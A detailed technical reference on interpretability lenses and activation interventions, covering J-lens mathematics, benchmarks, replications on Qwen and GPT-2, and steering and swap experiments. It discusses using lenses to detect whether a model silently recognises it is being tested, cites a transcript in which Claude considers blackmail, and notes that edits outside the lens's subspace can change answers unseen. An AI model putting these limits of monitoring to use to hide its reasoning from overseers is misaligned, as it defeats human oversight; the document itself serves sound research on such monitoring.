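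The J-space can be important to the model even if it accounts for only a small share of the variation. But the small share is a problem for claims of absence, because at least 90 percent of the variation lies outside the J-space. Some of that variation may not affect the output, and some may have effects that differ between texts and cancel in the average. The variance figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

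### The missing constant

The J-lens multiplies J̄ by a whole activation rather than by a change in activation. The following account of what this loses was derived for this reference and does not come from the papers on lenses.

Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the activations at which the fitting procedure takes its Jacobians J₁, J₂ and so on. To simplify, let f give the final activation at one position. Each Jacobian provides a first-order approximation of f at a new activation h, and the average of these approximations is

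average of [f(hᵢ) + Jᵢ(h − hᵢ)] = J̄ h + c

where

c = average of [f(hᵢ) − Jᵢ hᵢ]

The J-lens keeps J̄h and drops c. Before normalization, the score of a token with direction v is the sum of vⱼ × (hⱼ − 0) over the components of the activation h. This is gradient times input with a baseline of zero, except that the gradients come from other texts.

The J-lens therefore doesn't satisfy completeness, so its score for a word is not the amount that the activation contributed to that word. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness by averaging slopes along the line from the baseline. The J-lens averages slopes at activations from unrelated texts, which need not give the same total. In the earlier multiplication example, the output at (2, 1) is 2. If the slopes came from (2, 1) and (4, 3), their average would be (2, 3), and multiplying by the activation would give 7 instead of 2.

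The missing constant can also change which word comes first. Suppose J̄h gives scores of 2 for "real" and 1 for "test", and c would add 0 and 3. The lens ranks "real" first, while the full approximation ranks "test" first with a score of 4. Comparing the same word across two activations avoids this problem, because c is the same for both. For a pair of matched prompts with activations h and h′, the approximate difference in the final activation is

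f(h) − f(h′) ≈ J̄(h − h′)

The constant cancels, and the baseline is now a real activation the researcher chose, but errors from the borrowed slopes remain. The researcher has to take the difference before normalization, which would otherwise rescale the two readings by different amounts.

Golden's detached Jacobian needs no constant, but it is accurate only at the input used to compute it, so it doesn't justify omitting the constant from a lens that covers all texts.

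### When the averaged slope equals the regression slope

Yan and colleagues justify the J-lens differently. They show that, under certain conditions, J̄ is also the matrix that least-squares regression would find, which makes it the best linear predictor of the final activation once a suitable constant is added.

The proof is easiest to follow when h is a single number with mean μ and variance σ². Let p(h) be its probability density, and let s(h) be the slope of log p(h). If p is smooth and falls away fast enough at the extremes, integration by parts gives

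average of f′(h) = −average of f(h) s(h)

For a Gaussian distribution, s(h) = −(h − μ)/σ². Substituting this turns the right-hand side into the covariance of f(h) and h divided by the variance of h, which is the slope from regressing f(h) on h. The result, known as Stein's lemma, also holds for vectors, with matrices in place of the single numbers.

For other distributions, let r(h) be the difference between s(h) and its Gaussian form. The gap is then

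regression slope − average slope = average of [f(h) − mean of f] r(h)

The gap can be nonzero only if f is curved and the distribution is not Gaussian. Even then, positive and negative parts can cancel to make it zero. For example, if f(x) = x² and x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, both slopes are 2.

The average slope and the regression slope differ for the function min(x, 1) when x is spread evenly between 0 and 4. The function's slope is 1 for a quarter of the values and 0 for the rest, so the average slope is 0.25. The covariance of x and min(x, 1) is 0.208 and the variance of x is 1.333, so the regression slope is 0.156. The formula for the gap does not apply here because this distribution stops abruptly at its ends. If x had a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and variance, both slopes would be 0.193.

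| x | True value | Average slope times x | Regression line with its constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.563 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.641 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.719 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.188 |

At x = 2 the averaged slope gives 0.5, half the true value, while the regression line is much closer. Adding back the dropped constant of 0.75 would raise the averaged slope's reading to 1.25, which is too high. The regression line also has errors, since no straight line can follow the bend. Its root-mean-square error is 0.19, and Yan and colleagues treat this kind of error separately from the gap between the slopes.

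They estimated both kinds of error at each layer of Qwen3-8B. Both were smaller in layers closer to the output, as was the lens's measured error. They think this explains why the lens fails in early layers. The trend is plausible, because fewer nonlinear steps remain near the output. But their formula for the total adds a squared error in the output to a squared error in the slope, which have different units, so the total is difficult to interpret.

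Ostrow and colleagues reject the Gaussian assumption because transformer activations have heavy tails, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The outlier dimensions that Belrose and colleagues found in Pythia 12B are consistent with this. Without the assumption, the lemma does not show that J̄ is close to the regression matrix, so the gap between them has to be measured for each model and layer.

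The lemma also assumes that the final activation depends only on h, although later layers also use other positions. Suppose the output is h + z, where z comes from another part of the text and tends to rise by 0.8 when h rises by 1. The derivative with respect to h is 1, but the regression slope is 1.8 because h also helps predict z. This difference remains even if everything is linear and Gaussian.

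### Present content or future output

A lens that better predicts a model's output may be the wrong choice for a safety claim, because it can miss intermediate steps. Suppose a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. At some layer it may have worked out "spider" but not yet "8". If the activation already makes "8" predictable, training rewards a tuned lens for ranking "8" first and gives it no credit for "spider". Gurnee and colleagues argue that regression-based lenses skip ahead to the output in this way, while a Jacobian lens shows what the activation contains now. The earlier basketball example illustrates the same problem.

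However, using a Jacobian does not by itself guarantee that a lens will show the intermediate concept instead of the final response. Hernandez and colleagues averaged their map over prompts about a single relation, and it mapped Miles Davis directly to "trumpet", because a derivative includes every later step that responds to a small change. If the J-lens gives "spider" and not "8", part of the reason must be that its Jacobians come from varied texts, most of which do not ask about legs. A J-lens fitted only on safety tests could therefore behave more like Hernandez and colleagues' map and show the usual response to a test instead of the concept.

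The tuned lens has the advantage that researchers can measure its accuracy against the model's final output. Belrose and colleagues found that its predictions were closer to that output than the logit lens's, with much less bias towards particular words. They interpret its readings as the model's current best guess about the next token, refined from layer to layer. They also used the sequence of guesses to detect prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in the text a model reads, often with near-perfect accuracy. "Present content" has no comparable target to train on, so researchers can only test for it on problems where they already know the intermediate concept.

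The choice of lens depends on the claim. A tuned lens suits a claim that a model's refusal was predictable by the middle layers, although it shows only that the activation predicts the refusal, not that the refusal was already settled. For a claim that a model represented the concept of a test without writing it, a tuned lens can miss the concept because the next word is about something else. The Jacobian lens suits that claim better, but only at some depths. Barez and colleagues put its most informative range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the model, so failing to find the concept at an earlier layer is very little evidence that it is absent.

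<!-- Note to editor: S6 (Gurnee et al.) was not used as a source here. The tool's refusal ("not to be used", and not to look for it elsewhere) appears to cover the work itself. Statements about that work in this section rest on your brief and on other pages' accounts of it. Earlier sections also cite it, so you may want to check them. -->

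## Checking a lens against concepts the model is known to compute

Researchers test whether a lens shows what an activation currently contains by giving the model a problem whose intermediate concept they already know and checking whether that concept appears in the lens's output.

Given the prompt "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", the model should continue with "red". To get there, it presumably computes "Mars", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. If "Mars" is near the top of the lens's ranking at some middle layer, the lens has detected the intermediate concept. If only "red" appears there, the lens has detected the answer but not the intermediate concept.

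A model could have memorized the answer to a familiar question without representing the middle step. In that case, a lens that didn't show "Mars" would be correct. The test is therefore more informative over many prompts than on a single prompt.

### Six sets of prompts

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used six sets of prompts. One set contains two-step factual prompts, like the question about Mars. The table gives an invented example for each of the other five.

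| Set | Example | Concept to find |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign language | A question in Chinese asking for the opposite of "small" | "big", in English |
| Typo | "We moved house in Febuary" | "February" |
| Rhyme | The first line of a couplet, ending in "night" | "light", before the second line begins |
| Association | A passage about lilies, black clothes and a coffin | "funeral" |
| Order of operations | 2 × (3 + 4) | "seven" |

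Every concept in the real sets is a single token, because the J-lens has no direction for anything longer. For each prompt, Gurnee and colleagues chose one token position in advance and applied the lens there at every layer. They counted a concept as recovered if it ranked among the top k tokens at any layer. Pass@k is the fraction of concepts recovered.

Each lens's score is the area under its curve of pass@k against the logarithm of k, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. Suppose the best ranks on four prompts are 1, 5, 40 and 3,000, and the curve runs up to k = 100. The prompts contribute 1, 0.65, 0.20 and 0, so the score is their average, 0.46. Falling from rank 1 to rank 10 lowers the score as much as falling from 10 to 100.

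Counting a success at any layer gives a lens many chances to succeed by luck. If a lens ranked 50,000 tokens randomly and independently at each of 60 layers, a given word would reach the top 10 at least once on 1.2 percent of prompts, and the top 100 on 11 percent. Real readings are similar from one layer to the next, which lowers these figures, but common words rank higher than chance, which raises them. A pass@100 score is therefore hard to interpret without a measured chance level.

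### How the three lenses compare

The J-lens scored higher than the logit lens and the tuned lens on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step facts and associations, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and on associations and rhymes it recovered almost nothing. In those two sets, the lens reads at a full stop or a line break, where the next token carries little information about the concept, so a lens that predicts the next token is of little use for recovering it.

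Layer-by-layer readings show how each lens fails. On a two-step prompt about the colour of Mars, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" as the layers advanced. The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the same upper layers, but below layer 58 it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward. "Mars" appeared in some of its readings, but at lower ranks.

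Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses with one another on ordinary text. Up to about layer 33, no two lenses agreed on the top token, as one would expect if none produced meaningful readings there. Between about layers 38 and 58, the J-lens began to recover concepts that the logit lens missed. The gap began to narrow from about layer 62, and in the last few layers all three lenses gave the model's next token. The J-lens's advantage is therefore greatest around the middle of the network. In later layers, the logit lens is a reasonable substitute and needs no fitting.

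The J-lens did not need much data. The standard version for Claude Sonnet 4.5 averages across 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, but a J-lens fitted on 10 sequences already beat the other two lenses, and adding more improved it modestly.

Three other changes to the recipe also made little difference: using the median instead of the mean, holding attention patterns fixed while computing the derivatives, and taking derivatives of the second-to-last layer instead of the last. The second-to-last layer with the mean was slightly better at recovering concepts, possibly because the final layer mostly calibrates the next-token prediction.

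The choice of target positions matters more for interpreting the lens. A version that leaves out effects on later positions did only slightly better than the logit lens, so counting those effects seems to account for much of the J-lens's advantage on these tests. This makes sense for a concept such as "funeral", which the model is unlikely to write immediately after a full stop but may well write a sentence later.

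Pass@k measures how often a lens finds a concept that is present, but not how often it shows one that is absent (the false alarm rate). A claim that a model recognised a test needs both figures. If a model recognises a test in 10 percent of cases, and a lens shows "test" in 80 percent of those cases and 5 percent of the others, then 64 percent of the "test" readings are correct. With a false alarm rate of 20 percent, only 31 percent of them would be correct.

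### Replications on Qwen and GPT-2

Neel Nanda and colleagues fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 texts, and reproduced several of Anthropic's results. In its introduction to the commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, Anthropic calls this an independent replication of "some of our findings". The replication shows that the lens works outside Anthropic's models and code. Its success with 25 texts also fits Anthropic's finding that 10 were enough to beat the other lenses.

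A second attempt had the opposite result. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared the J-lens with the logit lens on 60 held-out prompts, recording how highly each lens ranked GPT-2's own next-token prediction at each layer. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. The post counts the remaining layer as a win for the J-lens, but the ranks it gives are 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens, which is a tie at best.

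This result conflicts with Anthropic's less than it seems to, because Gurnee and colleagues also found that the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. They regard this as a strength because they designed the lens to show intermediate concepts, not to predict the output. If a model computes "Mars" as a step towards the answer "red", a lens that ranks "Mars" first and "red" fiftieth passes a test of finding intermediate concepts but fails a test of predicting the next token.

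The post's other test is harder to dismiss because it measured how well each lens predicted the tokens one to five positions ahead, which is closer to what the J-lens is built to capture. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the J-lens was 8 to 9 nats worse at every distance. A log-probability 8 nats lower means a probability about 3,000 times smaller. In GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from 5.0 nats at one position ahead to 7.3 at five. Still, most upcoming tokens are ordinary words and punctuation, and neither test includes a known intermediate concept.

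The post fitted its first lens on 30 texts, then repeated the comparison with 150 and got much the same result. Since 10 texts were enough for Sonnet 4.5 and 25 for Qwen, a shortage of text is probably not the whole explanation, although a small model might need more. The choice of models may matter more. GPT-2 small and medium have 124 and 355 million parameters and date from 2019, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

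The choice of positions mattered a lot in GPT-2 but made little difference in Sonnet 4.5, where leaving out the first several tokens brought no meaningful improvement. A recipe that is robust in one model may need adjusting in another.

A better test on GPT-2 would use only two-step questions that the model answers correctly. If the model can't work out that the fourth planet is Mars, a reading without "Mars" doesn't show that the lens failed. Models this small may answer too few such questions correctly for a useful comparison.

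### Good scores from uninformative lenses

The GPT-2 experiments are also useful because their author found and reported two errors that can affect any test that scores a lens by the rank of a target word.

Word frequency can inflate a lens's scores. Suppose the 100 most common tokens make up half of all text. A lens that ignores the activation and always lists tokens in order of frequency would then give the correct next token a median rank of 100 or better, out of a vocabulary of 50,000. The constant in GPT-2's final normalization pushes both lenses towards such a list, which inflated their scores, but the J-lens still lost at all 11 layers when *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* subtracted the constant.

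The tuned lens has a related weakness. In the early layers of Anthropic's model, the tuned lens's learned matrix was effectively the identity, and almost all the difference between its readings and the logit lens's came from its learned constant, which is the same for every activation. The tuned lens therefore predicted the next token better than the logit lens at those layers without using any more information from the activation.

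The other error came from an attempt to simplify the J-lens by keeping only the largest 1 percent of the entries in its matrix and setting the rest to zero. The simplified lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, while the full version had lost at all of them. But across the 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ever came first, and the top five contained only filler such as commas and spaces. The lens scored well because filler is often the right answer, and it produced filler because most of the entries kept in the matrix belonged to two dimensions in which GPT-2's activations are abnormally large.

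These errors are easy to detect. Researchers can score a fixed list of common tokens on the same test as the lens, and count how many different tokens the lens ranks first. If the test uses known concepts, they can also check how often each concept appears in the readings of unrelated prompts. If "seven" reaches the top 10 on 60 percent of the sums where it is the intermediate result and on 50 percent of the other sums, the lens barely distinguishes between the two.

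### Attempts to improve the J-lens

Yan and colleagues argue that the many positions with small Jacobians add noise to the J-lens's average. They rebuilt the lens from only the 10 to 20 percent of positions with the largest squared Jacobians, and report that it became significantly better at reading out the correct intermediate concepts.

They also tried to separate the lens's ability to predict the next few tokens from its ability to show concepts from further away, by either removing the Jacobians that link a position to itself or keeping only those. The attempt failed because the two abilities rose and fell together. This suggests that one cannot easily filter the imminent output from a J-lens reading and leave the intermediate concepts.

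Large derivatives are not always useful. In GPT-2, keeping the largest matrix entries produced filler, and including the first positions in a text, which are often abnormal, made the lens worse. Selecting by energy could retain such positions. Yan and colleagues report a gain that is reassuring because they measured it on intermediate concepts, where filler does not raise the score.

The R-lens averages derivatives as the J-lens does, but computes them differently. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a release of matched lenses for eight models, describes a backward pass that follows the propagation rules used in RelP. Errors in a derivative can build up over the layers between the activation and the output, so better rules should help most in early layers. On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens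 first showed it at layer 14. The R-lens showed no gain on the smallest models tested.

The newest of these lenses combines several repairs. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which groups the activations at each layer into clusters and fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster. It then combines them:

J++ matrix = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + …

In the ordinary J-lens, each weight w is the cluster's share of the positions. The J++ lens learns the weights instead, and the main effect in practice is to discard clusters that give poor readings. Suppose that a small step along some direction raises a word's score by 1 in 95 percent of positions and lowers it by 20 in the other 5 percent. The ordinary average is −0.05, so the lens would miss the word. Discarding the bad cluster raises the average to 1.

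The J++ lens also uses the R-lens's rules and removes tokens that often appear without reason. It is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace a J-lens directly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it recovers intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens, but their short note gives no scores, and *Circuits Updates* describes its contents as preliminary.

A fair test of a lens with learned weights has to use concepts that played no part in choosing those weights. If a token filter removes a word such as "test" because it appears too often, the lens can never show that word, so any report that a concept was absent should list the removed tokens.

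So far, researchers who introduce a lens have mostly scored it on their own prompts and models, which makes the gains hard to compare. A shared benchmark would help, and *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026), a guide to the many variants, points to one called WorkspaceBench, designed for lenses of this kind.

### Concepts that take several tokens

Even with these repairs, the J-lens has no direction for a concept that has no single token. In a transcript where Claude considers blackmail, the J-lens showed the fragments "black" and "ext". A reader who already suspects blackmail and extortion can complete them, but an automated search for "blackmail" would find nothing.

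Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-lens on 126 two-step prompts whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long. The lens often ranked single-token concepts in its top 10, but its success fell sharply as the concepts got longer. Averaging the scores of a word's tokens did not help.

They then built a template lens, which has a direction for each of about 12,700 common words, whatever their length. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. The team averaged the model's activations at the ends of these passages, subtracted the average for all words, and corrected for the ways in which activations generally vary. In symbols, the direction for a word w is

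t = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is the average activation for the word, μ is the overall average, Σ is the covariance of the activations, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. This is the standard formula for the direction that best separates two groups with the same covariance, here the contexts where the model is about to say w and all the others.

The template lens did about equally well at every length. On single-token concepts, it was slightly worse than the J-lens in this test and slightly better in another. But because it is fitted to the model's upcoming output, it sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. A small set of words also came up in many transcripts where they had no apparent relevance. The lens also needs a vocabulary chosen in advance, and each word takes a few hundred runs of the model.

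A further extension, the oracle lens, produces whole phrases. It uses one model trained to turn phrases into template directions and another trained to propose phrases whose directions add up to roughly the activation. In the blackmail transcript, it produced "personal leverage over him" at an unremarkable word in an email's sign-off. Its phrases accounted for only 31 percent of the variance in Claude Haiku 4.5's activations, after rescaling to equalize their variation across directions.

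### What an empty reading shows

A lens can also miss a concept the model is using, even when a suitable token for it exists. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in British spelling and asked for the next word. The model continued with "colour", so it must have registered the dialect, but the dialect's name appeared at few or no positions in the J-lens. When they asked the model to name the dialect, the name appeared at several positions in the same passage. They got the same result for register, tone, and whether an upcoming clause was singular or plural.

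A second experiment compared the J-lens with a probe. The probe was the difference between average activations on texts with and without a property, minus the part in the J-space. A sentence in the past tense raised the probe's reading by six standard deviations, but the word "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. By analogy, a model could adjust its behaviour to signs that it is being tested without "test" ever appearing in a J-lens reading.

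The two readouts also disagreed in the opposite direction when the model was instructed to imagine that a piece of JavaScript code was written in Python. "Python" rose by several standard deviations in the lens, while the probe for real Python code hardly moved. Similarly, a lens reading of "test" could mean that the model is considering the idea of a test without having concluded that it is in one. In two other tasks, mentioning a concept in the prompt was enough to make it appear in the lens on most trials, so prompts that contain the word "test" are poorly suited to detecting whether the model has recognized a test without saying so.

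In roughly the first third of the network, J-lens readings are mostly noise. This may mean that the kind of content the lens is meant to detect only emerges later, as Gurnee and colleagues conclude, or that the content is already there but the averaged derivatives are too inaccurate to show it.

The R-lens result favours the second explanation, at least for some concepts. If "Japan" is readable at layer 2, the J-lens's failure to show it before layer 14 was a fault of the lens. The layer 2 reading may reflect only an association with the word "sushi", and it does not show that the model uses the concept that early. But the information was still present, so a claim that it was absent until layer 14 would be false.

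The delay matters little for a concept that persists into later layers, because the J-lens eventually detects it, but the J-lens would never detect a concept that the model uses early and then drops. When an improved lens detects something an earlier lens missed, that is evidence that the earlier lens's detection rate was lower than people had assumed.

The effect on a safety claim can be large. Suppose the chance that a model has recognised a test is 50 percent, and the lens gives false alarms 5 percent of the time. If the lens detects recognition in 80 percent of cases, an empty reading lowers the chance to 17 percent. If a better lens then shows that the first lens's true detection rate was 40 percent, the same empty reading lowers the chance only to 39 percent.

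<!-- Note to editor: (1) The J++ post and the WorkspaceBench post were not among the pages, so their numbers are missing here. (2) Yan et al.'s 18.7 to 22.1 from your brief is left out, because the supplied text stops before that results table. (3) The R-lens and Qwen replication details, and the comparison of the present-token J-lens with the logit lens, come from your brief and the background-only pages, so they carry no source marker. (4) My note in the previous section said a tool had barred Gurnee et al. This time the page was supplied with instructions for citing it, so I used it. If the bar still stands, the material marked S2 needs to come out. -->

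## Checking by intervention whether the model uses what the lens reads

A lens can correctly show a concept that the model doesn't use for its current task. In an experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read passages in languages such as Spanish without being told the language. The language's name appeared in the J-lens at similar rates whatever the task. The researchers then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations. The model now answered "French" when asked to name the language, and its answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when it had to continue the passage.

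The result was similar across eight passages. The replacement covered only the question's tokens, so the model may still have used "Spanish" at the passage's token positions. Even so, no one could have determined from the reading alone which answers depended on it.

### Adding, removing and swapping a concept

Let v be a word's lens direction, scaled to length 1, and let h be an activation. Steering adds the word's concept by replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Ablation removes the concept by subtracting the part of h that lies along v, leaving h − (v · h)v.

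A swap exchanges two concepts. Let V be the matrix whose columns are their two directions. The coordinates c are the amounts of the two directions that, added together, come closest to h. If σ exchanges the two coordinates, the new activation is

h + V(σ(c) − c)

For example, suppose the direction for "Soccer" is (1, 0, 0), the direction for "Rugby" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (4.6, 0.8, 7). The Soccer and Rugby coordinates are 4 and 1, because 4 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) gives the activation's first two numbers. Swapping the coordinates gives 1 × (1, 0, 0) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.4, 3.2, 0). The third number stays at 7, so the new activation is (3.4, 3.2, 7).

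| Intervention | New activation | "Soccer" reading | "Rugby" reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4.6, 0.8, 7) | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Add 2 × "Rugby" | (5.8, 2.4, 7) | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Remove "Soccer" | (0, 0.8, 7) | 0 | 0.64 |
| Swap | (3.4, 3.2, 7) | 3.4 | 4.6 |

Because the directions overlap, adding "Rugby" also raises the reading for "Soccer", and removing "Soccer" takes away most of the reading for "Rugby". The swap avoids this by changing both coordinates at once. The size of the change depends on the activation, so the swap does almost nothing if both coordinates are near zero.

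### Swapping the word a model is about to say

Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" as one trial in an experiment covering 14 categories, such as sports and countries. In each trial, they swapped the model's choice for another member of the category that was not among the model's ten most likely answers. They counted the trial as a success if the new word reached the top five. Swaps along J-lens directions succeeded in 88 percent of trials.

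To test whether directions outside the J-space would work as well, they built a fuller vector for each concept. They took the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split the vector into its J-space part, made from 16 token directions, and the remainder.

| Direction of the swap | Typical share of the concept vector's variance | Success |
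|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | – | 88% |
| J-space part | 6–7% | 59% |
| Remainder | about 93% | 5% |

All the changes had the same size. The J-space part is only about a quarter of the vector's length, so matching the sizes enlarges it roughly fourfold. The experiment therefore shows that a change of a given size works much better along the J-space part, but it doesn't show how much each part contributes when the model runs normally.

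The 5 percent success rate from swapping the remainder could come from later layers that recompute the concept and write it into the J-space. To test this, the team repeated the swap while clamping the relevant J-lens coordinates to their values from the unaltered run, at every layer and position. The success rate fell to zero. This result is partly built into the test. Near the output, a word's J-lens direction is almost the direction the model uses to score that word, so clamping it keeps the score down however the concept reaches the output.

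Success on this task is also less surprising because the J-lens is built from the effects of activations on output words. In a more demanding version, the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations. They added one word's direction to the activations during the user's message, and in most trials the model named that word when it reported what it had detected. The model did not write the word earlier in its reply, so the direction did more than make the word more likely everywhere.

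### Swapping a concept the model never writes

The two-step prompts are a better test of use because the swapped concept is an intermediate step, not the answer. In the question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. The team repeated this on 50 prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the original concept. The answer implied by the replacement became the model's top output in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

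Swapping "spider" for "ant" could change the answer directly if the direction for "spider" overlapped the direction for "8", and "ant" overlapped "6". In that case, this swap should start to work at the same depth as swapping "8" for "6". In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, however, the swap of the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier. This supports the claim that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer.

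Another check uses the arithmetic prompt (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, whose intermediate results are 21 and 42. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model much more likely to answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it much more likely to answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The same number led to different answers depending on which step it replaced, so a simple push towards particular words could not explain both results.

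The team also repeated the comparison of J-space part and remainder on 90 two-step prompts, this time representing each intermediate concept by a probe built from average activations on prompts that imply the concept in different ways. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent. When the team clamped the intermediate concept's J-space coordinates, the success rate for swapping the remainder fell to 6 percent. This clamp is more informative than the one in the naming task because it holds the intermediate concept fixed, not the answer. The 28 percent still matters for safety work because someone who edits only the remainder can change the answer without touching the part that the lens reads directly.

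### What success and failure show

These swaps are large and apply at every token position across a band of layers, so a successful one shows that the direction still has the expected kind of effect after a large move, which the derivative does not guarantee. It does not show that the Jacobian predicted the size of the effect, because the experiments counted changed answers and did not compare predicted with actual changes in the logits.

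A failed swap is harder to interpret. In one experiment, the researchers swapped a country, month, animal or number in prompts that asked for different facts about it, such as a country's capital, language or continent. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, including 42 of the 48 for countries and none of those for numbers.

The failures were concentrated in cases where the original concept was only weakly present along its lens direction, so there was little to swap. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that the lens gets wrong. Gurnee and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Doubling the swap raised the total to 101 successes, so some of the original failures came from moving the activation too little. In the example with "Soccer" and "Rugby", however, doubling the swap gives coordinates of −2 and 7,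 and the model may never produce a negative "Soccer" coordinate.

An error in the lens direction does more damage when editing an activation than when only reading from it. Suppose the lens direction v has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with u, the model's real direction for a concept. If the activation contains 4 units of u, removing its component along v takes away 2 units of v, which reduces the amount along u only from 4 to 3. The behaviour may then stay the same because three-quarters of the concept remains, even if the model uses that concept. Subtracting 8 units of v would bring the amount along u to zero, but it would also push the activation 6.9 units in an unrelated direction, which could itself change the behaviour.

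The effect of removing a concept can also depend on the layer. One test used 63 prompts, each with a sentence that implied something without naming it, such as France through croissants and the Louvre. Removing the implied concept in the early layers of the J-lens's useful range barely affected the model's ability to name it. But when the model was told to name something else, the same removal made it about five times as likely to name the implied concept anyway. Removing the concept in late layers made the model less likely to say it under either instruction. A researcher who tried only the naming task at the early layers would have wrongly concluded that the model did not use the concept there.

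### When the model reads its own altered text

Neel Nanda, who reviewed the work at Anthropic's request, trusts interventions less when the model generates a long text afterwards. Steering against a word makes the model less likely to write it, and the model then reads its own output as it continues. Its behaviour may change because of what it did or did not write, even if the intervention did not affect its unwritten reasoning.

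For example, suppose a model writes "this is a test" in 70 percent of its replies, and writing it raises its refusal rate from 60 to 95 percent. The overall refusal rate is then 84.5 percent. If an intervention does nothing except cut the share of replies with that sentence to 5 percent, the overall rate falls to about 62 percent. This large drop would not be evidence that the model had been using a silent concept.

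The two-step swaps largely avoid this problem because they measure the next token after a fixed prompt. For longer outputs, researchers can intervene only on the prompt's tokens, or hold the written reasoning fixed and measure the final decision. They can also ban the same words from the output without changing the activations, and compare the effect with that of the intervention. If the ban changes the behaviour just as much, the intervention adds little evidence that the model uses the concept without writing it. Researchers need the same check when they remove directions for test recognition and then count harmful actions in the text that follows.

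### Interventions that open a new route

An intervention can also succeed through a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x. The hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and the output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries x to the output.

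Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and on 5, then patches the first run with values from the second. Patching h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But patching along the direction (1, 1, 0) also gives 5, even though it leaves h₃ unchanged. The runs differ along this direction only because h₁ differs, but the patch splits that difference between h₁ and h₂. The activation becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Removing the direction can mislead in the same way. Taking the part along (1, 1, 0) out of (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. Both interventions suggest that the network uses this direction, although h₂ normally contributes nothing to the output.

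Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it has the intended effect, in this case making the model favour the wrong name. The table shows how much of the original logit difference between the names each patch removed. A figure above 100 percent means the model came to favour the wrong name on average.

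| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction without its inert part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The inert part of the direction is whatever the next weight matrix maps to zero. In this MLP, at least three-quarters of the dimensions are inert. If the direction carries a signal that the model uses, removing the inert part should not change the patch's effect much. In the MLP, removing it eliminated most of the effect, and patching the whole MLP activation had not shifted the answer as intended at all. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the patch created a signal in the MLP instead of finding one. They argue that patches in the residual stream are less prone to this problem.

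In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a good direction will often have an inert part too. When they remove the inert part from h₃ itself in the tiny network, patching gives 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject the direction that everyone agrees is correct.

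However, the figure of 1.8 comes from leaving the stripped direction shorter than length 1. Makelov and colleagues define patching with a direction of length 1, which makes the output 5. Stripping and rescaling (1, 1, 0) also gives 5, because only one direction in this network can affect the output. We therefore can't tell from this network whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

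The reply is stronger on the experiments. The MLP patch changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2 percent of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can shift by a large fraction without changing the answer. For example, it roughly halves when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components can each supply part of a signal. Wu and colleagues also object that a second experiment, on factual recall, trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts.

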